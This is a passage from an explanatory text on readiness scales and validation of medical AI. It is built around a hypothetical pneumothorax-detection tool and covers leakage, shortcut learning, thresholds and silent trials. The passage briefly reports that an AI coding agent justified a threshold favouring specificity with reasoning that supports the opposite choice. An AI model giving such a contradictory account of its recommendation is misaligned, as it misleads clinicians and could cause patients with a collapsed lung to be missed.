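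In one of the case histories, a product for spotting defects in manufactured metal went back from MLTRL 9 to 4. Data differed so much between sites that the balance between false alarms and missed defects shifted, and the team added a check for this to its routine tests. Hospitals also differ in their equipment and patients, so the maker of the X-ray tool should expect similar problems.

### The weakest part sets the level

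Under MLTRL, a system is only as mature as its least mature part. The pneumothorax tool has at least three parts. Their levels below are invented for illustration.

| Part | State of the work | MLTRL |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The code meets product standards, and engineers have checked the model on X-rays from several sources | 6 |
| Data pipeline | It loads archived image files but has never received a live X-ray | 4 |
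| User interface | Radiologists outside the team have seen a demonstration | 5 |

The whole tool is therefore at MLTRL 4. An average would give 5 and hide the fact that nobody knows whether the tool can receive images from a working scanner. The maker can also use the rule to decide where to spend money. Further work on the model can't raise the tool's level, and taking the pipeline to MLTRL 7 would raise the tool only to 5, because the interface is at 5.

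This scale starts at 0, so most of its levels have lower numbers than the equivalent NASA levels. Vasquez and colleagues match MLTRL 4 to level 5 of the generic scale. The same tool could be rated level 8 on the generic scale because it is authorised, so counting the pipeline lowers its rating by about three levels.

The tool's level depends on who lists its parts. If the maker leaves out the pipeline because it considers that the hospital's responsibility, the tool moves from level 4 to level 5 without any new work. The rule also gives a clumsy settings page the same weight as a pipeline that loses images, unless the assessor counts only essential parts, as Vasquez and colleagues do in their version.

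A more serious limitation for medicine is that no MLTRL level requires a study of patients. The scale's medical example is a "neuropathology copilot", which helps experts examine images of brain tissue. Its TRL Card, a summary of the project's status, puts it at MLTRL 4 and gives an accuracy above 97% on the five main types of brain cancer. The card also lists the assumption that images in use come from exactly the same sensor as the training images. This information is useful for engineering, but the copilot could pass every later review, up to MLTRL 9, without anyone finding out whether it improves patients' diagnoses.

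### A level holds for one breadth of task

A robotic vacuum cleaner that roams the floor has been at TRL 9 for years. A robot that picks up objects, cleans around them and puts them back while people and pets walk past is far less ready. Cleaning robots therefore have no single readiness level. Martínez-Plumed, Gómez and Hernández-Orallo (2020), in *AI Watch*, a report for the European Commission, therefore plotted readiness against generality, the range of tasks and conditions a technology can handle. Martínez-Plumed, Caballero and colleagues (2022), in *AI Watch*, updated the charts and added more technologies.

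A chart of readiness against breadth divides a technology into steps from narrow to broad, each including everything in the step before, and shows the highest TRL that any company or research team is estimated to have reached at each step. The estimate usually falls as the steps get broader. One example is expert systems, which are programs that reason from stored knowledge and have medical roots. Systems with narrow, fixed knowledge were rated at TRL 9. Systems with narrow but uncertain and changing knowledge, including some for diagnosis, were rated from TRL 5 to 9 because many of them need people to keep them up to date. Systems with broad knowledge and common sense were rated at TRL 1.

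The pneumothorax tool could have its own chart, with levels from the clinical scale. It is at level 5 for adults in emergency departments. If the maker has tried it on children's X-rays from only one hospital, it is at level 4 for patients of all ages. It may be only at level 1 for finding any abnormality on any chest X-ray. The intended use determines which level applies.

Breadth can also include fairness. In the chart for facial recognition, equal accuracy across age, race and gender is a separate step, broader than recognising faces in a crowd. By the same reasoning, an X-ray tool that works well only on men is less general than its label suggests, and its readiness level for "adults" should be the level that the evidence on women supports.

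General language models are the hardest case because people tend to make the broadest claims about them. In 2022 Martínez-Plumed and colleagues gave them high ratings for ordinary language tasks, TRL 3 to 5 for tasks that also involve images or sound, and TRL 1 to 3 for reasoning and common sense. Those ratings are out of date, since commercial models now routinely do much of what the report placed at the research stage. This makes it more important to state which tasks a rating covers. Note-taking software built on language models has reached level 7 on the clinical scale, while none of the generative systems in the large intensive-care review had passed level 5. The same underlying model could be in both groups. "Language models are at level 7 in medicine" is therefore too broad to be usable. A usable claim specifies the model and how it is used, such as "this model, drafting consultation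 notes that a doctor checks, is at level 7".

Vasquez and colleagues turn this into two rules for assessors. First, a broad claim gets only the level that the evidence for it supports, which is usually lower than the level of the narrow case that somebody tested. Second, a product doesn't automatically get the readiness level of its ready-made components. A company may build a prototype dosing adviser on a popular chatbot in a week, but the chatbot's millions of users have not tested the adviser. Good results on many clinical tasks are some reason to expect good results on a new one, but they don't replace a test of the new task, particularly where a wrong answer could be a tenfold overdose.

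The charts have weaknesses as evidence. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues concede that the shape of a curve depends on how they define the steps, and that dividing one step into several can make a steep change look gradual. The ratings are also expert opinion from a fairly close-knit group. Ten of the 15 experts on the 2022 panel worked at the Polytechnic University of Valencia, as did three of the authors, and one of the ten was an author. Finally, because a chart records the best performer at each step, a hospital can't use it to look up the product it has been offered.

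### Mature products can still be untrustworthy

Even when a readiness level is stated for specific patients and a specific task, a product can be at a late stage of development and still not be something anyone should rely on. Optum's care-management software would have been at level 9 on the generic scale the whole time it was underestimating the needs of Black patients.

Browne, Pike and Bailey (2024), in *A Proposed Framework for Artificial Intelligence Safety and Technology Readiness Assessments*, responded to this problem in national security with the AI Readiness Level. It adds five criteria to the ordinary levels, which Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, describe as gates on the way to deployment:

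- Alignment: the system's behaviour stays within the goals and ethical limits that its commanders set.
- Justified confidence: tests, including tests under stress, give good reason to expect reliable performance.
- Governance: somebody is accountable for the system, controls its versions and monitors it after release.
- Data readiness: the training and test data represent the conditions of use.
- Human readiness: users have learned to work with the system and know when to doubt it.

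A high score at one gate can't make up for failure at another, as it could if the scores were averaged. If no radiologist on the emergency rota has been trained on the pneumothorax tool, the tool fails on human readiness, however good its sensitivity. Browne and Bailey would still allow deployment with a known shortfall when the need is urgent, provided the people in charge record the shortfall and plan around it.

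Browne and colleagues applied this framework to hypothetical systems. According to Vasquez and colleagues, the case studies include commercially mature systems that are at TRL 9 but score as low as 1 on the AI Readiness Level. This shows that a system can score high on one scale and low on the other under these rules, but it doesn't show how often real products fail. The thresholds are also vague. Browne and Bailey say that the framework would need concrete indicators for governance, and they accept that what counts as "aligned enough" is partly a value judgement.

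Readiness levels began in spaceflight, where a group from NASA, the US Space Force and the National Reconnaissance Office has since proposed a scale with two dimensions, readiness and trust. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) argues that the older levels assumed human controllers, and that an autonomous spacecraft takes over some of those people's authority. The same reasoning applies to radiology. At the same readiness level, the Finnish-tested product that reports normal X-rays by itself needs much stronger evidence than the pneumothorax tool, which leaves every reading to a radiologist.

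### Grading the X-ray tool

The most practical of these alternatives for a hospital is probably the Trust Calibration Maturity Model, developed mainly at two US national laboratories. Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues (2025) designed it to help users trust a system as much as it deserves and no more, and describe it in *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model for Characterizing and Communicating Trustworthiness*. An assessor first names the user and the task, then grades the system from 1 to 4 on five dimensions. Grade 1 means nobody has addressed the dimension in a way that helps the user. Grade 2 requires basic steps, grade 3 systematic analysis, and grade 4 comprehensive analysis that also covers the people using the system. To receive a grade, a system must meet all of its criteria.

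The tool's task is to flag suspected pneumothorax on adult emergency X-rays so that radiologists read those images first. Suppose the archived X-rays from the three outside hospitals included 300 with a pneumothorax and the tool flagged 270 of them. Its sensitivity would be 90% (95% confidence interval about 86% to 93%). The other facts in the table are also invented.

| Dimension | What the maker has done | Grade | What is missing for the next grade |
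|---|---|---|---|
| Performance characterisation | Measured sensitivity and specificity on the task, with confidence intervals | 3 | Measurements of how radiologists perform with the tool |
| Bias and robustness | Listed the main likely biases, compared men with women, and compared the three hospitals | 2 | Systematic tests across age groups and scanners, with the results given to users |
| Transparency | Marked the suspicious area on each image and looked into a few odd results | 2 | A systematic study of how the model reaches its outputs, explained to users |
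| Safety and security | Put the tool on a contractor's servers, whose protections the hospital can't check | 2 | Deliberate attempts to attack or misuse the tool, and control over who sees the images |
| Usability | Built a working screen and written a manual | 2 | Formal usability tests, fuller training and a way to collect users' comments |

This profile is more informative than "level 5". A hospital could ask the maker for results by age group and scanner, or refuse to send images to the contractor. Steinmetz and colleagues regard grade 4 as an aspiration for most systems and expect the right target to vary with the task, so grades of 2 across the profile are not necessarily a reason to reject the tool.

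The performance grade records how well people know the tool's performance, not how good that performance is. A tool that found only 180 of the 300 collapsed lungs would also get a 3 if its maker had measured its performance as carefully. Steinmetz and colleagues therefore intend the grades to appear alongside the performance figures.

The safety grade is poorly suited to medical devices. Steinmetz and colleagues define safety broadly, as preventing harm from the system, but the criteria in their table concentrate on misuse, attacks and access to data. A clinician who reads "safety: 3" would probably assume that someone had studied the harm from missed cases, but the grade may mean only that testers tried and failed to break into the system.

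### The case for a single number

Supporters of the simple scale can point out that people use it. When US auditors advised the Department of Defense to acquire nothing below level 7, every programme manager could understand the advice and check whether a project complied. If a rule required grade 3 on performance, grade 2 on transparency and a satisfactory report on governance, people would argue about compliance in every case. Hobbs and colleagues, who want a second dimension, still say the plain levels allow consistent comparison between technologies.

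A funder with thousands of projects needs a simple way to compare them. ERA-LEARN's *EC Report on Technology Readiness Levels (TRL) to analyse Technology Progression* describes how the European Commission uses TRLs to track projects in its Horizon Europe research programme. Most projects start at TRL 1 to 3, and almost half reach TRL 6 to 8 by the end. To summarise five-part profiles in the same way, the Commission would first have to reduce each one to a number.

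The richer scales also take more time and work to apply. Browne and Bailey expect that a system may need thousands of simulated test cases, and they acknowledge that audits and ethics reviews will slow approval. Lavin and colleagues say their framework may be overkill for simple uses. The framework also relies on the developer's internal records, so a hospital could not work out a product's MLTRL on its own. When a scale gives a profile, a maker can advertise the one 3 and leave out the four 2s.

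A bare "level 5" is also ambiguous because there are many readiness scales. Hobbs and colleagues named seven alternatives to the TRL in 2022, including separate ones for algorithms, data and human users. Later scales include an eleven-level one for AI use cases and *Prompt Readiness Levels (PRL)* (2026), which has nine levels for the instructions people write for language models. Each scale addresses a real complaint, but each addition increases the ambiguity.

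The defence is convincing for sorting and screening, since a single level makes it easy to set aside tools that nobody has tried outside the hospital where they were made. But the level was never designed to measure safety or fairness, so the defence fails when a buyer treats the number as a verdict on either. A hospital can avoid that mistake without a new scale by asking the maker to state, next to the clinical level, the intended use, the version tested and the least mature part.

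### How well anyone has tested the scales

A scale is reliable if different assessors give the same system the same rating, and it has predictive value if systems with higher ratings do better afterwards. The US audit of weapons programmes provides at least some evidence, from outside medicine, that the plain TRL has predictive value. The newer scales rest mainly on argument and examples. Lavin and colleagues call MLTRL "proven", but their case histories cover projects that used it, without comparing them to matched projects that did not. Steinmetz and colleagues demonstrate their model on two combinations of system and task.

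RAIL, the automatic classifier from Vasquez and colleagues, rates products on a unified scale that shares the name AI Readiness Level with the framework of Browne and colleagues but has different rules. One AI agent proposes a level. Six others each look for a stated weakness in one area, such as data quality or the legality of using the data, and can cap the level at 6 or 4. An ordinary program then takes the lowest of the proposed level and the caps. It also caps the level at 7 for any product in a regulated field whose description mentions no certification. A final agent can lower the result but can't raise it.

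Vasquez and colleagues tried this on ten graduate theses from one institution. They also had a single language model rate the same theses on three scales in one pass.

| Scale and method | Average level | Range |
|---|---|---|
| NASA's TRL, single model | 4.7 | 4 to 6 |
| TRL as adapted for AI by Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, single model | 6.2 | 4 to 7 |
| Unified scale, single model | 4.7 | 3 to 5 |
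| Unified scale, RAIL | 4.5 | 3 to 5 |

The choice of scale made a large difference. Two theses got a 4 on NASA's scale and a 7 on the version adapted for AI, even though the same model read the same text. One of the theses rated 7 described reconstructing a single real object with a real camera. The model's output included the caveat that a test on one object left the method's generality in doubt, but the rating was still 7. On the unified scale, RAIL's separate agents gave the same ratings as the single model on eight theses and rated the other two one level lower, but took about six times as much computing time.

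This does not establish that RAIL is accurate. No experts had rated the theses, so Vasquez and colleagues had no correct answers to compare its levels with, and they do not claim otherwise. They used one model with one random seed, so a second run might give different levels. An earlier assistant that they cite was compared with human experts on the ordinary TRL scale. It matched the experts exactly on four of eight prototypes and came within one level on three more. That may be accurate enough to sort grant applications, but on the clinical scale one level can be the difference between archived images and live patients, and human raters disagree about such cases too.

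RAIL also assumes that there is no problem with a dimension if the description doesn't mention it, which could reward leaving problems out. One of the ten theses, on detecting tomatoes, went down from 5 to 4 because its author reported that the real validation images were unevenly divided between classes. The cap would not have applied if the author had left that out. Under the same rule, a medical device maker who reports that the test set contained few women would get a lower level than a competitor who used the same test set but didn't report this. An assessor of medical devices would do better to treat missing information as a gap and ask for it.

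To learn whether any of these scales predicts which devices hospitals will have to correct or withdraw, researchers would have to rate a group of devices before release, with at least two assessors working separately, and then track what happened to each device. The hard part would be persuading companies to share the records that the assessors need.

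## What tests on stored patient data can support

At levels 3 to 5 on the clinical scale, a system has run only on recorded cases. Tests on such cases are fairly cheap and put nobody at risk, but they can go wrong in several well-known ways, most of which make the system look better than it is.

Before the external test that put the pneumothorax tool at level 5, its maker would have run an internal test. Suppose the maker took 200 X-rays from the hospital that supplied the training data, 100 with a collapsed lung and 100 without, and the tool flagged 95 of the first group and 10 of the second. Its sensitivity would be 95% and its specificity 90%. Both figures depend on how the maker chose the X-rays, how it decided which lungs had collapsed, whether it kept the test images separate from the training images, and what score it set to trigger an alert.

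### Choosing the X-rays

The half-and-half mix is convenient because collapsed lungs are rare, and the maker would otherwise need thousands of X-rays to find 100 cases. The mix does not by itself distort sensitivity or specificity, but it makes the alerts look far more reliable than they will be in use. In the test, 95 of the 105 alerts were correct, a positive predictive value of 90%. In an emergency department where 2% of X-rays show a collapsed lung, that value would be only about 16%, or one correct alert in six. Prevalence can be lower still. *Diagnostic Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Radiographs*, a 2024 study of emergency patients, found a prevalence of 0.38%, at which fewer than 4% of the tool's alerts would be correct.

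Published tests also use equal numbers of positive and negative cases. *Evaluating AI Models for Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs* tested two general AI models on 2,000 public X-rays, half of which showed a pneumothorax (collapsed lung). One model found 88% of the collapsed lungs, and 55% of its positive calls were right, which implies a specificity of about 28%. If only 2% of the X-rays had shown a pneumothorax, about one in 40 of its positive calls would be right.

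Sensitivity also depends on which patients are in the test set, because some collapsed lungs are much easier to see than others. Nakamura, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax*, tested a commercial product at a Tokyo hospital on X-rays of emergency and intensive-care patients lying on their backs, a position that makes a pneumothorax hard to see. The product found 61% of the collapses overall. It found 97% of the large ones (those with a pocket of air more than 35 mm deep) and 45% of the small ones. At those rates, its sensitivity would be about 87% on a test set where four-fifths of the collapses were large, and about 50% on one where only a tenth were.

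### Deciding which lungs had collapsed

Investigators compare the tool's output with reference labels, which record someone's judgment of what each X-ray shows. The easiest source of labels is the original radiology report. NIH-CXR14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health, got its labels from software that searched the reports for diseases. If a radiologist overlooked a small lung collapse, the label is wrong. The test then records a false positive when a model finds the collapse, and scores a model that has learned to overlook such cases as correct.

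Hahlbohm, Starke and colleagues (2026), in *External validation of a top-ranked model*, found that rechecking scan labels changed a model's test results. They used computed tomography (CT) scans from 1,038 patients in Dresden to test a model that had come second in a competition to find blood clots in the lungs. The model flagged 17 scans that were labelled as having no clot. When the team rechecked these, five contained a clot and two were uncertain, so the model was clearly wrong on only ten. The team rechecked only 30 of the other negative scans, chosen at random, so some scans with clots that both the radiologist and the model missed may still be counted as correct answers.

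For pneumothorax, a CT scan from around the same time is a better reference than the report, but researchers must still decide whether to count collapses that are visible only on CT. In *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*, Basar, Seker and colleagues (2026) tested a CE-marked product on 940 adults at four hospitals in Turkey and Bulgaria. They counted a pneumothorax only if radiologists could also see it on the X-ray, which is fair to a tool that analyses only the X-ray. Nakamura and colleagues counted every collapse that the CT showed. The first product detected 19 of 21 (90%) and the second 61%, but these figures don't show which is better, because the studies used different references and different patients.

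Both studies also included only patients who had had a CT scan, which doctors don't order for everyone who has a chest X-ray. Basar and colleagues therefore warn against applying their predictive values to ordinary X-ray patients.

### Keeping test images out of training

Data leakage happens when information from the test set gets into the development of the model. Splitting the images at random can cause it. NIH-CXR14 has between three and four images per patient on average, so a random split puts X-rays of the same person in both the development and test sets, and the model may do well on the test partly because it was developed using other X-rays of the same patients. Splitting by patient avoids this. Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues (2026), in *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model*, split by patient wherever the records identified patients. Elsewhere they had to split by image,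 so some leakage could remain.

A team can also leak the test set by using it repeatedly. Suppose the maker builds 20 versions of the X-ray model, each with a true sensitivity of 90%, and tests them all on the same 100 collapsed lungs. If the versions make their errors independently, there is about a 70% chance that at least one finds 95 or more. The maker could report 95% for a model that is no better than the rest. Real versions tend to make similar errors, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. Zhao and colleagues had an AI coding agent refine each model over up to 30 rounds, and gave the agent no access to the test set until the last round was over.

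### Chest drains and other shortcuts

A model may learn to recognise a shortcut, something that merely tends to accompany the disease. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) gives as examples the pen marks that doctors draw around suspicious moles and the position of the patient in X-rays for COVID-19. For pneumothorax, the best-known shortcut is the chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to let the air out. A model that has learned to spot drains will find many collapsed lungs that doctors have already treated, but the pneumothorax tool is meant to find the untreated ones.

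*Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays* (2020) cites a dataset in which more than 70% of the X-rays with a pneumothorax also showed a drain. If the maker's internal test had a similar mix, the tool might have found 69 of 70 collapsed lungs with a drain and 26 of 30 without. The total is still 95 out of 100, but the sensitivity for untreated patients is 87%. That figure is rough because it comes from only 30 cases.

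The effect in real models has been large. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier model that reached an AUROC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen X-ray with the disease than to one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. The newer model that Pedersen and colleagues examined had a much smaller gap, scoring 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. This may be progress, but software had labelled the drains on the images without pneumothorax, and it had missed a drain in three of the five images that the team inspected. Such errors could make a real gap look smaller. The team also found a skull X-ray labelled with lung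 diseases in a Spanish public collection.

External validation won't necessarily expose this shortcut, because other hospitals use drains too. The maker has to report the results for X-rays without drains separately. Developers can reduce the problem once somebody has identified it. In one of Zhao and colleagues' projects, a clinician warned the coding agent about drains, and the agent trained a drain detector and used it to balance the training data. On drain-free X-rays from a hospital in Nagoya, the AUROC rose from 0.701 to 0.898. Any chest doctor can see a drain, so this shortcut was much easier to notice than one based on a faint difference between two scanners' images.

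### Setting the threshold

The model gives each X-ray a score, and the tool raises an alert when the score passes a threshold. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms and more missed cases. Suppose the maker of the X-ray tool decided after the internal test that false alarms on 10% of clear images were too many. It raised the threshold and then ran the external test, which gave the sensitivity of 90% and specificity of 95% used in earlier examples. If the figures from both tests held in an emergency department with 10,000 X-rays and 200 collapsed lungs, radiologists would get 490 fewer false alarms with the higher threshold, but the tool would miss ten more patients. Choosing the threshold is a clinical decision that depends on how soon a radiologist reads the X-rays that the tool does not flag.

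The coding agent's guidance for Zhao and colleagues' pneumothorax model recommends a threshold with about 60% sensitivity and 84% specificity. The agent justified favoring specificity by saying that a missed pneumothorax is more harmful than a false alarm, but that is a reason to favor sensitivity.

The maker should fix the threshold before it sees the test results. Hahlbohm and colleagues chose theirs to maximize combined sensitivity and specificity on the same scans they used to measure performance, so their figures of 80% and 97% are probably slightly too high. Basar and colleagues kept the manufacturer's setting, so their results are closer to what a hospital would get on the first day.

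An AUROC summarises performance across all thresholds, but a hospital can use only one. Plain accuracy is a worse measure, because where 2% of X-rays show a pneumothorax, a tool that never raises an alert is 98% accurate. If clinicians will see the score itself, the maker also has to check calibration, meaning that about 30% of the X-rays with a score of 30% should show the disease. Pedersen and colleagues' models had respectable AUROCs but were poorly calibrated, mostly because they were overconfident.

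### How much a small test can show

Another 100 collapsed lungs would have given a slightly different result. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. The Wilson interval is a good choice for small samples and for results close to 100%:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

p is the share of cases found, n is the number of cases, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 95 cases found out of 100, the interval runs from about 89% to 98%.

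Small samples are most misleading in subgroups. Suppose 12 of the 100 patients with a collapsed lung were lying down, and the tool found 11 of them. The maker could advertise 92% for this group, but the Wilson interval runs from about 65% to 99%. The lower end is hardly better than the 61% that Nakamura and colleagues found for another product on X-rays of such patients. (The simpler textbook formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), gives 76% to 107% here, but the true rate can't exceed 100%.) The Wilson interval for Basar and colleagues' 19 out of 21 is 71% to 97%.

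A test with no failures at all still leaves room for some. If the software has processed 300 X-rays without crashing, the highest crash rate that fits this result reasonably well is the one that would produce 300 successes in a row only 5% of the time:

(1 − r)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so r = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

If a test on n stored cases finds no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n for any reasonably large n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If a device loses none of 300 X-rays in a test, a hospital that takes 10,000 chest X-rays a year could still lose about 100 of them.

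The maker can also work backwards from the precision it wants. To estimate a sensitivity of about 95% to within d either way, it needs roughly

n = z² × 0.95 × 0.05 / d²

cases with the disease. For 5 percentage points this is about 73, and for 2 points about 456. If the maker collects X-rays as they come and 2% show a pneumothorax, 456 cases means about 22,800 X-rays. A claim of equal precision for women and for men needs that many for each.

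These formulas account only for chance. If most of the collapsed lungs in the test have chest drains, a larger test with the same mix of cases will narrow the confidence interval but leave the estimate biased.

### Results at other hospitals

Researchers published at least 731 studies of diagnostic and prognostic models for COVID-19 in the first 12 months of the pandemic, according to *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024). A 2021 review by Michael Roberts and colleagues examined 62 studies of models that used chest X-rays or CT scans and judged none of the models fit for clinical use, because of flawed methods or biased data.

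Models still tend to do worse on data from elsewhere. Hahlbohm and colleagues cite a review in which 81% of algorithms lost performance in external validation, and nearly a quarter lost at least 0.1 in AUROC. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a 2025 review, found that all six models it covered lost some performance, often mainly in specificity. One of them, which detects fractures, had been trained on younger patients and produced many more false positives in older ones.

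The size of the loss varies widely. Two meta-analyses from 2026, *Machine learning in neuroimaging for predicting H3K27M mutations in diffuse midline gliomas* and *Imaging-Based AI for Predicting Pathological Complete Response in Esophageal Cancer*, found small average differences. In *Machine Learning for Parkinson’s Disease Biomarkers*, a review from the same year, some models showed no loss and others became almost useless.

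| Source | Task | Internal result | External result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Machine learning in neuroimaging* | Predicting a mutation from brain scans (pooled) | AUROC 0.91 | AUROC 0.88 |
| *Imaging-Based AI* | Predicting response to treatment for oesophageal cancer (pooled) | Sensitivity 77% | Sensitivity 73% |
| *Machine Learning for Parkinson’s Disease Biomarkers* | Parkinson's disease from brain scans (one study) | Accuracy 96.4% | Accuracy 98.2% |
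| *Machine Learning for Parkinson’s Disease Biomarkers* | Parkinson's disease from speech (one study) | AUROC 0.98 | AUROC 0.78 |
| *Machine Learning for Parkinson’s Disease Biomarkers* | Parkinson's disease from handwriting and movement, new languages (one study) | Balanced accuracy about 82% | Balanced accuracy about 38–65% |

The averages in the first two rows are reassuring about models in general, but a hospital buys one model, which could be the one that drops from 0.98 to 0.78. The meta-analyses also grade the certainty of their pooled figures as low or very low.

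A model can fail seriously while its AUROC stays stable, because its scores can shift across the decision threshold without changing order. *Cross-Dataset Generalization in Phonocardiogram Murmur Classification* tested models that detect murmurs in heart sound recordings. On outside data, sensitivity and specificity became unbalanced, and two of the simpler models detected no murmurs in one collection. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* found that AUROC fell less on average than its researchers had expected. However, it also describes a 2019 sepsis prediction competition in which AUROC fell only slightly at a new hospital, but the models scored worse than making no predictions on a measure that rewarded timely warnings.

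The number of hospitals in a test can also mislead. Basar and colleagues used data from four hospitals, but 17 of their 21 pneumothoraces came from one hospital and another had none, so they largely tested sensitivity for pneumothorax at a single hospital. For lung consolidation, which had more cases, sensitivity ranged from 43% to 86% between hospitals.

### Exam scores and language models

Makers of language models often support medical claims with scores on public sets of exam questions. These questions are stored cases too, but further from clinical work than archived X-rays. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested 14 models on 3,076 questions from four such sets. The best two scored 94.7% on questions from the US medical licensing exam, where the pass mark is 60%.

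One reason for caution is contamination. The questions are all over the internet, so a model may have met them in training. Nananukul and Kejriwal showed models only the answer choices and asked them to reconstruct the question, and the strongest models managed this for about one question in four. But those models did about as well on the questions they could not reconstruct, so memory probably explains little of their scores. (A model may also have memorised a question it can't reconstruct, or guessed one from unusual choices.)

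The format matters more. Without the answer choices, average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%, and the two models specialised in medicine fell furthest. Some of the drop may come from the test itself, since some questions make little sense without their options and another language model graded the free-text answers. The result still fits with *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues, 2026), which found little sign of contamination but concluded that standard multiple-choice scores are not a reliable measure of medical competence.

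Benchmark saturation, in which the top systems' scores bunch together, makes it hard for a buyer to compare products. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a study of 60 widely used AI benchmarks that found 29 were highly saturated. A saturated benchmark may still be valid, but a one-point gap between two models near the top is almost no evidence of which is better.

Exam questions are also unrealistically tidy. Somebody has already examined the patient, picked out the relevant facts and made sure that there is one right answer. In a clinic, a patient with chest pain may not mention last week's fall, and the notes may contain another patient's test result. Benchmark designers could investigate whether models that do well on tidy questions also do well in clinics, but *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2025), a review of 56 medical benchmarks, found that 45% did not address the link between scores and clinical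 performance at all.

### TRIPOD+AI and PROBAST+AI

Two checklists help readers find the weaknesses described above. TRIPOD+AI, which concerns reporting, has 27 main items that a paper about a prediction model should cover, including the intended users, the source and dates of the data, the reasons for the sample size, and performance in important subgroups with confidence intervals. The paper should also describe how the test data differ from the training data, how the team approached fairness, and whether patients took part in the research.

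A paper that fully describes a bad study can still satisfy the TRIPOD+AI checklist. Collins and colleagues say that the checklist is not a tool for judging quality. They also write that "there is no such thing as a validated prediction model" and prefer the word "evaluation", because a result from some hospitals in some years does not establish how the model will perform elsewhere or later.

*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) is a tool for judging the quality of studies. It updates the older tool that reviewers used when they rated more than half of intensive-care studies at high risk of bias. It has 16 questions about how a model was developed and 18 about how it was evaluated. The two parts are separate because an evaluation can be excellent even when the model is poor, in which case it reliably shows the model's poor quality. The questions cover the patients and data, the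 inputs to the model, the outcome, and the analysis. An assessor rates the risk of bias in each area as low, high or unclear.

The internal test of the X-ray tool would get several unfavourable answers. The maker picked equal numbers of sick and healthy patients, so the sample does not represent an emergency department. One question is whether the model's inputs would be available when it is meant to be used, and a drain is not present before the diagnosis. Other questions cover sample size, leakage and calibration. Assessors must also rate applicability, meaning whether the patients, inputs and outcome match the use they have in mind, so a study of adults has poor applicability to a children's hospital however well it was done.

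Applying the tool still takes judgement. One of its questions is whether the people who set the labels did so without knowledge of the model's inputs. Basar and colleagues' radiologists looked at the X-ray itself to decide whether a pneumothorax was visible, so a strict assessor would answer "no", although the radiologists had a good reason and had not seen the AI's output. Moons and colleagues allow for this by not treating one "no" as automatically meaning a high risk of bias.

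### What a good result establishes

A test on stored data is most conclusive when the system fails. If the X-ray tool finds only 60% of obvious collapses in clean archived images, there is little reason to connect it to a hospital's systems. Hahlbohm and colleagues' model found every clot in the main arteries of the lungs but missed 45 of the 72 patients whose clots were only in the smallest branches. A maker that finds such a weakness in archived data can fix the model or narrow its intended use before any patient depends on it.

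A good result supports a claim about accuracy under stated conditions. For the X-ray tool, this is the level 5 claim about archived X-rays from three outside hospitals, and it holds only for the version and threshold the maker tested. The claim can extend to women, older patients and images without drains if the test included enough of each. Investigators can also compare two products by running them on the same archive with the same labels, which is much fairer than comparing the makers' marketing material.

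Tests on stored data can also support limited claims about how software affects doctors' readings. Nakamura and colleagues had six intensive-care doctors read stored X-rays, first without the software's markings and then with them. The three residents' sensitivity for collapsed lungs rose from 47% to 57%. The three specialists found about as many collapsed lungs as before but raised fewer false alarms. This is good evidence that the markings can improve a reading. It is weaker evidence that they would do so on a night shift, because the doctors knew they were in a study, saw an unusually high share of collapsed lungs, and always got a second look at the image when the markings appeared.

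Results like these justify a trial on live data. Basar and colleagues recommend further prospective studies of their product under a radiologist's supervision, and do not claim that it saves time or improves patients' outcomes.

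## Silent running, supervised use and clinical trials

Levels 6 to 8 on the clinical scale test a device in a working hospital, first with live data, then with clinicians who see the output, and finally in a comparison with ordinary care. In a test on stored data, every X-ray is complete and already on the computer, but in a hospital an image may arrive late, in an unfamiliar format or not at all, and somebody has to decide what to do about each alert.

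### Level 6: live data, hidden output

Suppose a hospital runs the pneumothorax tool silently for three months on its emergency department's 2,500 chest X-rays, 50 of which show a collapsed lung. One portable scanner labels its files in a way the software does not recognise, so the tool never processes them. Six of the 50 collapsed lungs are in those files, because the sickest patients tend to be X-rayed at the bedside. The tool flags 40 of the other 44, a sensitivity of 91%, which is close to the maker's figure. But X-rays queue on the server in the evenings, and in 12 of those 40 cases a radiologist had opened the image before the result came back. An alert could therefore have led to an earlier reading for only 28 of the 50 patients (56%).

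The archive test could not reveal either problem, because somebody had already gathered the files and nobody was waiting for the answer. Neither problem concerns the model, and an engineer could probably fix both within weeks.

A silent trial in Toronto exposed a much worse failure. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that uses ultrasound images of children's swollen kidneys to predict which children will need surgery for a blockage. On held-back images from the hospital's archive, the model had an AUROC of 0.90. Between August and December 2020, researchers ran it on 523 new kidney scans from 150 patients, while the clinical team treated the children as usual without seeing the predictions. The AUROC fell to 0.50, which is no better than guessing. The model flagged every kidney, so its sensitivity was 100% and its specificity was zero.

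The researchers first suspected a change in the patients, who were younger than those in the training data and had more of their blockages on the right side. Giving the model each child's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUROC only to 0.51. The file format caused most of the problem. The archive images were JPEGs and the new scans were PNGs. Saving the new scans as JPEGs before the model processed them raised the AUROC to 0.84. The team then retrained the model on both sets and ran a second silent trial, on 711 scans from 202 patients. The AUROC was 0.92, but specificity was 52%, compared with 69% in the archive test.

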